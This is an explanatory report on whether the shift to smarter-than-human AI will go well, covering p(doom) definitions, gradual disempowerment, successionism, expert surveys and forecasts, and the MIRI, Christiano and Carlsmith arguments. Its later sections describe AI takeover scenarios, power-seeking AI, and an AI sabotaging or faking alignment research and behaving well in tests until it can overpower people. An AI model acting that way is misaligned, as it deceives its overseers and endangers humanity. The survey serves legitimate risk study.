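# Will the transition to smarter-than-human AI turn out well for humanity?

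## What would count as a good outcome

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across nearly all intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, though some writers use the term more loosely. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay sceptical of the danger, uses "general superintelligence" to mean only AI that is generally better than humans at almost any cognitive task, which would include a system slightly ahead of people. The transition is the period in which AI goes from below human level to well above it and society adjusts. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved some of the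 most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Their abilities remain uneven, and no system yet matches skilled people across the whole range of intellectual work.

Whether the transition goes well depends partly on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. The most feared outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Jecker et al. (2024) trace the concept to a 2002 definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Permanence distinguishes existential catastrophe from other disasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and includes the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, among its examples. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently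 lose control over their collective future. It is called an AI takeover if AI systems cause it by seizing control against human wishes.

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes catastrophe. The term was mostly insiders' slang until September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely share such estimates, which may be 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. People use the term for different catastrophes and often do not specify which one they mean.

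### One set of beliefs, three numbers

A good outcome could mean only that AI does not kill everybody. It could also require that humans keep control of their future, or that most people flourish. The most demanding standard is that the future achieves most of the value it could have had, and a pleasant world might fall far short of that.

An outcome can meet one of these standards and fail another. A superintelligence that ran the world kindly would leave people flourishing but powerless. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", after the Japanese word for a life's purpose, in which people are safe and comfortable but adrift because machines do every meaningful activity better. They also describe futures with vastly more suffering than all of history so far, so survival alone does not guarantee a good outcome. *Varieties of doom*, an essay that divides doom into separate outcomes, includes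 merely failing to get utopia as one of them.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose Ana assigns a 5% probability to extinction, 15% to survival without control, 30% to a mediocre future under human control, and 50% to a very good one. Three interviewers ask her how likely things are to go wrong.

| The question | What Ana adds up | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI drive humanity extinct? | 5% | 5% |
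| Will humanity die out or permanently lose control? | 5% + 15% | 20% |
| Will the future be worse than very good? | 5% + 15% + 30% | 50% |

Ana has not changed her mind between interviews, and a newspaper could correctly report any of the three figures as her p(doom). But it would be wrong to subtract that figure from one and call the result her chance of a good outcome. Subtracting 5% or 20% would suggest that she gives a good outcome a 95% or 80% chance, when she gives a very good future only 50%. The subtraction counts the mediocre future as a good outcome.

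The formal definition doesn't settle Ana's answer either. If the mediocre future is permanent and falls drastically short of what humanity could have achieved, it fits the second half of the definition of existential catastrophe, and her answer to that question jumps from 20% to 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody currently knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, tried to set a precise threshold for a question on the prediction site Manifold, *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. An outcome counts as "okay" if it achieves at least 20% of the maximum attainable value and existing humans don't die or suffer any other awful fate. The threshold is explicit, but Ana would still have to decide whether her mediocre future reaches 20% of the maximum, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

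Real people's statements raise the same difficulty. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted two Anthropic researchers. Evan Hubinger wrote that AI could "kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Ana would answer 5% to Hubinger's wording and, if she counts loss of control as similarly bad, 20% to Marks's. Hubinger's figure also covers only ten years, while hers has no end date.

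### Losing control to obedient machines

Even if developers solve alignment, so that every AI system does what its owner asks, humans could still end up in Ana's 15%. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without an AI revolt or a sudden jump in capability.

They start from the fact that economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, some of the time. Part of the reason is deliberate steering: people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The other part is dependence. These systems run on human labour and human thinking, so a society that badly neglects its people eventually damages itself. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the dependence matters more than the steering, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen it absent. (They use "alignment" for this fit between a whole society and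 what people want, as well as for single AI systems.)

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour for over a century. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas gain by supplying it, and she can pay for it because somebody values her work. If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute for nearly all human thinking, most income no longer goes to workers. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes those jobs disappear sooner. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a few prosperous early years would be weak evidence against this worry.

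Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and even autocrats have needed some public acquiescence. Kulveit and colleagues, following the sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of the growth of inclusive institutions, including public schooling and wider political rights, to that need. Rulers who live off taxes on AI profits would have far less reason to educate, satisfy or represent their citizens.

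Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so a creed that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. This roughly limited the damage a creed could do. If AI systems write, select and spread culture largely among themselves, that limit disappears. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the early example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and screenshots about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company. The harm was small, but the behaviour had persisted in a way that depended on machines.

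Disempowerment could leave people comfortable or starving, and Ana's 15% could include either. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, through investments or government payments, but lose nearly all their say over where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities, and extinction becomes possible.

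Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would struggle to stop a gradual loss of influence to AI even if they noticed it, because the remedies fail together. For example, voters might use the state to protect wages, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and persuasion, which brings them more profits. Resistance would therefore be hard, but it could still succeed, since people would hold votes and economic leverage for much of the process and could use them early.

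*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans lose influence. That assumption needs an argument, because AI progress depends on investment, electricity, chip factories and public tolerance, and a society in which most people are losing their livelihoods may not keep supplying them. Disempowerment could stall, perhaps unpleasantly, well before it became permanent. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that there are pressures toward disempowerment, but a weaker one that those pressures would make it irreversible.

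### A few people with many machines

Nobody has to intend gradual disempowerment. But once rulers need people less, somebody could also take power on purpose, and much faster.

Anyone who wants to seize a country, or hold one against its people's will, needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to process them and engineers to keep the electricity on. Any of these people can refuse, leak or desert, and coups have collapsed when enough of them did. AI that can do their jobs removes this check. A president, general or company executive with exclusive control of the most capable systems could direct surveillance, cyberattacks, propaganda and eventually autonomous weapons with only a handful of people knowing. Insiders at a developer could also train a hidden loyalty into models that a government later installs. Aligning a system with its owner's goals doesn't protect against this, because the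 system will pursue those goals even if they are bad.

Grey and Segerie list a stable totalitarian regime that cannot be removed among the existential outcomes, alongside extinction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use as one of four main sources of danger. Some people worry most about people misusing AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more troubled that some humans will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

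The main objection is that anyone plotting to seize power with AI would have rivals. Other companies, other governments and the existing army would also have AI, and could use it to uncover the plot. Developers can train models to refuse to help. Software also cannot control territory without soldiers or drones, which take time to assemble in secret. A takeover would therefore require one group to get far ahead and stay there, and how likely that is depends on how fast AI improves once it starts doing AI research. The objection is weaker for a government that already commands an army and wants AI only to stay in power permanently.

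### Whether AI could acceptably replace humanity

Everything above treats the end of human control as a loss, but a minority of thinkers, whom journalists now call successionists, disagree. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor".

They hold this position for different reasons. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* disapprovingly quotes a 1989 article in which the roboticist Hans Moravec cheerfully predicted that humanity had less than a hundred years left, offered advice on hastening the end, and welcomed the machines that would follow as the children of human minds. In a passage that appears in If Anyone Builds It's *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), imagines AIs killing everyone, asks whether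 that would be so bad, and calls it arrogant to think the human form should last forever. The economist Robin Hanson argues that people's biological descendants would also come to hold values their ancestors found alien, so AI descendants who inherit much of human culture would bring a familiar kind of change at a faster pace.

In defining existential catastrophe, rather than advocating any outcome, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have whatever properties made humans matter morally. That condition might not be met, because nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, and a successor that won power by accident might have none of the relevant properties.

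The disagreement affects the statistics because people define existential risk differently. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) compares two definitions. The philosopher Toby Ord's concerns the extinction of humanity or an unrecoverable decline in its potential, while Bostrom's concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include happy machines even if no humans were left. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* notes that Ord, too, uses "humanity" broadly and would include new kinds of moral agents. A successionist could therefore share Ana's beliefs about what will happen and still count part of her 5% as good outcomes.

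Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. He objects to impartiality between species. If well-being counts the same whoever has it, and digital minds can have far more of it than people can, then digital minds become what philosophers call utility monsters, beings who gain so much from every resource that maximising total happiness means giving them everything. Hendrycks therefore distinguishes "hx-risk", the risk to humans in particular, from the usual "x-risk".

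In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum thread about the article, one commenter complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes where it leads, and added that slave owners would have disliked where it led too. Another pointed out that successionism gives no reason to hurry, since a misaligned superintelligence would not aim at anyone's well-being, human or artificial. A third objected that Hendrycks's own alternative, Eigenism, which gives closer connections more moral weight, values the family dog about 75% as much as all strangers from different cultures combined.

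One can prefer humans without adopting that theory. *Why I am not a successionist* defends a plain attachment to one's own descendants. It contrasts humans evolving from apes with apes breeding llamas that grow clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the apes and inherit the planet. Probably few people would want to be those apes, however admirable the llamas were. The two sides actually disagree about whether that reluctance is a moral reason or a bias.

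### The objection to the whole framing

Some scholars of AI ethics think the question is badly posed. When a 2023 open letter asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that talk of a future utopia or apocalypse distracts from what companies are doing now. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without consent, the rapid spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. On this view, asking whether superintelligence will save or destroy humanity accepts the companies' account of what they are building.

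Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced both hopes and fears to a family of ideologies they call TESCREAL, an acronym whose terms run from transhumanism to longtermism. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical reply, concedes that they have a point, since Yudkowsky, who wants AI research paused indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay costs lives, share a number of assumptions. But it is odd to put two people who want opposite policies under one label. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) continues the political side of the critique, objecting that companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent.

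A cruder version is that the industry made the danger up. Ball (2026), in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story the industry has imposed. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that experts with no company ties are just as concerned, and that the company leaders now giving warnings gave the same ones before they had companies. That is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't address the worry about attention, because sincere warnings can also crowd out other news.

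Concerns about AI's present harms and about future catastrophe overlap too much to be rivals. Gebru and Bender list concentrated power among the present harms, and it could also let a small group take over a country. Workers who lose bargaining power to AI today are experiencing an early, mild form of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. The two concerns do compete to some extent for legislators' and journalists' limited time, but a law that forced developers to disclose what their systems do and answer for the damage would serve people worried about stolen data and people worried about extinction equally well.

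## What surveys and forecasting panels say

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the results. This is the largest available survey of how likely AI researchers think a good outcome is, but it is three years old, and ChatGPT had been out for less than a year when they replied.

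Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Good outcomes got more probability than bad ones from 68% of respondents. Of these optimists, 48% gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome, while 59% of the pessimists gave at least 5% to the extremely good one. The median probability was 5% for extremely bad and 10% for extremely good, so much of the optimism was about a future that is good on balance rather than extremely good.

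Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who got the plainest version, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Newspapers reported both figures, the median as "5%" and the mean as "one in six". A few high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is the middle answer, 5%, but the mean is 15.6%, mostly because of the 60%. Changing the 60% to 99% would raise the mean further and leave the median at 5%.

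Another version asked only about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two versions, so no respondent was inconsistent. But because a change of wording doubled the median, it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 5% and 10%.

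### Who answers, and what they worry about

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. Grace replied in *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%.

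That is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the headline figure. It also means that many of the answers behind it came from people who had barely considered the question, some of whom may have written 5% to mean "unlikely". Respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. A much smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), likewise found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This may be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because people who are already worried choose to study them.

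Researchers at University College London thought it was a mistake to ask for probabilities. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, more than AI Impacts had. When AI researchers were asked what one thing most worried them about AI, the most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, while 4% named alignment and control and 3% named existential risk. Of those surveyed, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier poll.

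O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the focus on speculative dangers. But it's compatible with the 5% median, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud that is already happening. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people invited. No one was paid to take part.

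More recent evidence suggests researchers have become more cautious. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that over half the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of the AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

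People who work on the danger full time give much higher numbers. Before a summit on existential security in February 2026, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

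People who think the risk is tiny are unlikely to build a career on it or be invited, and the organisers accept that the sample leans toward concern. One critic added that they had chosen guests partly for a shared outlook. A weaker selection effect applies in the other direction to AI researchers, because people who expect AI to be a disaster are less likely to spend their lives building it. Attendees also disagreed about the question. One put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

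### A tournament that changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether discussion would bring specialists and superforecasters closer to agreement. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-range geopolitical questions. Participants forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams that came to include both groups, and revised them over several months. They could earn money for writing persuasive explanations. Because the organisers couldn't score the long-range forecasts until 2100, they also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

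The tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 3% to AI causing human extinction by 2100, according to Grace and colleagues, who compared the tournament's results with their own. The superforecasters gave 0.38%, about an eighth as high. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap, even though both groups had read each other's arguments and had a financial incentive to be persuasive.

In September 2025 the institute scored the forecasts that could be checked by then. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%; AI reached that level in July 2025. But people who did well on the near-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction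 risk, so the results do not show which group was right about 2100.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP is the best current source because its surveys are recent and cover benefits as well as harms.

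In April and May 2026, 57.5% of the panel's experts, 69.8% of its superforecasters and 42% of its members of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). These figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, so someone who expects a good result but sees a 10% chance of disaster counts the same as someone who expects a good result and sees no chance of disaster.

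The next wave, in May and June, dealt with disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It gives conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities on the assumption that something else happens first. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI was:

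| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, so AI accounts for most of the estimated risk. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. Because catastrophe is defined by death toll, the estimates also leave out the nonviolent loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

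Combining the two columns into one number requires a probability for each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow. Readers pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, and the institute corrected its wording. Treating those shares as rough probabilities, and assuming a risk of 2% to 10% in the middle scenario, gives an overall risk by 2100 of 4% to 8%. That may be too low, because in the panel's original description of slow progress, AI in 2030 rarely produces new and workable solutions to difficult problems, and AI had already passed that point in mathematics by late 2026.

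The June and July wave covered benefits, again assuming slow or rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The experts expected annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 1.65 million in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. They also expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% in recent decades, while growth in poorer countries would stay close to 6%.

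The panellists did not expect people to feel much better about their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10, people worldwide rated their own lives at 5.44 on average in 2025. Most of the panel's median forecasts rise only to 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whether progress is slow or rapid. Some panellists expected the wealth to stay in few hands, and others feared a crisis of purpose. The measure may be partly why the forecasts rise so little, since people judge their lives against the best life they can imagine, and that may improve too. Taken at face value, though, the forecasts describe a healthier, richer future that still hardly meets the standard that most people flourish.

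LEAP's forecasts are hard to reconcile with those of another group of experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts considered 24 AI risks and gave 18 of them each more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which works out to about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi estimates imply a far higher chance of at least one catastrophe, unless nearly all 18 risks strike together or not at all. One possible reason for the difference is that LEAP asked about a single event,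 whereas in the Delphi study many small frauds might add up to $100 billion in losses.

### Why nobody can collect on doom

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which scores predictions, or on Manifold, where people bet play money. Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with strong records. All three are better known for forecasting when AGI will arrive than whether it will go well. In the figures Grace and colleagues collected, Samotsvety's median year for AGI was 2043, while Metaculus's was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. Metaculus also hosts questions about the world five years after AGI, which bear more directly on whether the transition goes well.

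Prediction markets rely on paying people who are right, so they can't reliably estimate the risk of extinction. A trader who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone should still pay nothing for a share that pays $1 if it does, because she wouldn't be alive to collect. Sellers keep the money and never have to pay out, so the price falls toward zero whatever traders believe. Yudkowsky's Manifold question about an "okay outcome" has a milder form of this problem, because people who bet against it can collect only if they survive a bad outcome.

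Bettors can get around this by having the optimist give the pessimist $100 now, with the pessimist repaying $200 in 2040 if humanity is still here. But the terms they agree on will depend on interest rates and on whether the optimist trusts the pessimist to pay, as well as on their beliefs about AI.

### The estimates side by side

| Group | Question | Horizon | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
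| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Are good outcomes likelier than bad? | Long run | 68% of respondents say yes |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
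| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 2100 | Median 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) |
| LEAP experts, superforecasters and public, 2026 | Positive effect on the US? | 20 years | 57.5%, 69.8% and 42% of respondents say yes |

The estimates differ partly because the questions differed. Ana would answer 5% to the tournament's question and 20% to the summit's without changing her mind, a fourfold difference. But the summit median is about 65 times the superforecasters' median, so most of that gap must come from who was answering.

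Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on how people are asked to express them. When the tournament's organisers asked college graduates about extinction from AI, the median was 5% when they answered in percentages, and about one in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so the format may affect them less, but nobody has shown that it doesn't affect them.

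Waiting will not settle the matter either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.6% chance of reaching 2100 unharmed and the median summit attendee gave it 75%, so that outcome would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only about 4 to 3. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts.

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked against what happened, and most have been too low. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one in September 2026. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey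 had closed. Both camps in the persuasion tournament had also underestimated AI progress.

These forecasters' record of underestimating AI progress doesn't by itself show that they are underestimating the danger, though they may be. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of killing everyone. Her estimate of extinction from AI is 0.5%. If she learns that AGI is certain to arrive, her estimate doubles to 1%, still well below the experts' 3%. If faster arrival also leaves less time to prepare, she should raise her estimate of the chance that AGI, once it arrives, kills everyone. How far she should raise it depends on whether people could control such systems and would react to early warnings, and scores on mathematics benchmarks are weak evidence about either.

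## The arguments for a bad, a good or a mixed outcome

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, makes the bleakest forecast. In *The Problem* (2024), it argues that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument has four premises, and critics differ on which they reject.

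### Four premises for extinction

MIRI's first premise is that developers can't choose an AI system's goals, because nobody writes them by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and many different goals could lead to the same high-scoring outputs. Yudkowsky compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their goal, as their use of contraception shows.

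Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, rejects the comparison in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks animal breeding is a closer match because developers can shape training deliberately, and he expects that humans bred for friendliness would mostly be friendly. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), adds that language models have turned out surprisingly friendly. He also cites experiments in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way made its behavior worse in general, which suggests that good traits might also come together.

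The second premise is that almost any goal would bring an AI into conflict with people, even if it didn't hate anyone. More energy and computing power would help it achieve whatever it wants, and people use those resources too and can switch it off. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to attempts to prove this premise mathematically, including an attempt that Soares co-wrote. The premise could still be true without a proof, but it would then rest on informal argument.

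Third, a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity. MIRI expects AI to pass human level quickly, as it did in the board game Go, where programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares imagines an AI that hires people online to do its laboratory work and designs tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood, then kill everyone at once. Christiano thinks that by the time one AI could do that, slightly weaker AIs would already have transformed research or attacked in some cruder way.

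The last premise is that there is no second try at aligning a smarter-than-human AI. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody could learn from a failure here. Tests on weaker systems may mislead, because an AI that can't yet overpower people has a reason to behave well. Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right the first time it really counts, but he thinks they can learn something beforehand.

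### Christiano's middle position

Christiano thinks AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that no existing alignment plan is likely to work without heavy revision. But he expects AI to improve gradually, which would let researchers study deception and other failures in systems too weak to take over. He also expects AI to greatly speed up alignment research by the time it can double the pace of AI research, and he thinks checking a proposal is usually much easier than inventing one.

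An AI with bad goals might deliberately do poor alignment research. Alexander points out that it would also want its successor to share its goals, so it would have to do good research in secret while handing humans a fake version. That would be harder to hide than just doing the research poorly.

Progress since 2022 has looked more like Christiano's picture. Companies use AI heavily in their own research, and no system has jumped from harmless to unstoppable. But Yudkowsky did better on one forecast, where he gave AI a higher chance than Christiano did of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Gradual progress so far also can't refute a claim about systems stronger than any that exist.

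Warnings help only if people act on them. Soares expects that people won't, because governments failed to ban risky virus research even after COVID. Carlsmith, the philosopher whose report Soares was discussing, replied that much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl changed what countries did about nuclear power.

In 2023 Christiano gave probabilities for several kinds of bad outcome, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out. They fit together like this:

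| What happens | AI takeover | Most people die within 10 years | Ruined future |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive the decade | 11% | – | 11% |
| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a war | – | 9% | 9% |
| The future goes permanently wrong in some other way | – | – | 15% |
| **Total** | **22%** | **20%** | **46%** |

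He expects most people to survive in half of the cases where AI takes over, because he thinks an AI might care about humans a little. The 15% includes outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or, in his words, "driving ourselves crazy". The other 54% is not his probability of a good future. He warned that his figures were so rough that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

Alexander reaches a similar total. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity and, if they don't, a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential. The total is 20% + (80% × 30%) = 44%.

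### Multiplying six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, Carlsmith (2021) made his reasoning easier to inspect by breaking the argument into six premises. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Soares later gave his own probabilities.

| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
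| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **69%** |

Events have made the first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021. Setting both to 100% raises Carlsmith's product from 5% to 10%. Doubling the third premise to 80% as well raises the product to 20%, while halving it to 20% returns the product to 5%. So readers who are sure that powerful AI is coming can still reach very different estimates, depending on how hard they think alignment is. Carlsmith found that low and high inputs gave results from 1% to 40%, and in May 2022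 he raised his own estimate above 10%.

Soares objects to multiplying the premises' probabilities, as well as to the probabilities themselves. He argues that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, and six premises at 50% multiply to under 2% whatever the subject. The same method can make survival look unlikely. In his example, survival requires twenty years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%.

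Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true, but it is hard to estimate them that way. Suppose alignment is either easy, which makes two premises false, or hard, which makes both true, and each case is equally likely. The probability that both premises are true is 50%, but someone who forgets that the premises are connected multiplies 50% by 50% and gets 25%.

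Carlsmith correctly replied that some arguments do need several things to go wrong, and that humanity might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. Still, correlated premises are a good reason to treat his original 5% as too low. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* makes the same objection to a blogger who multiplied five stages, and notes that five stages at 90% each multiply to only 59%.

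### Sceptics about loss of control

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doubts that superintelligence is close or that it would seek power. He has argued that the urge to dominate comes from humans' evolution as a social species, and that engineers can build AI with fixed objectives and guardrails. His position challenges MIRI's first two premises. But MIRI's argument doesn't depend on an urge to dominate, because an AI could seek power simply because it would help it achieve its goals.

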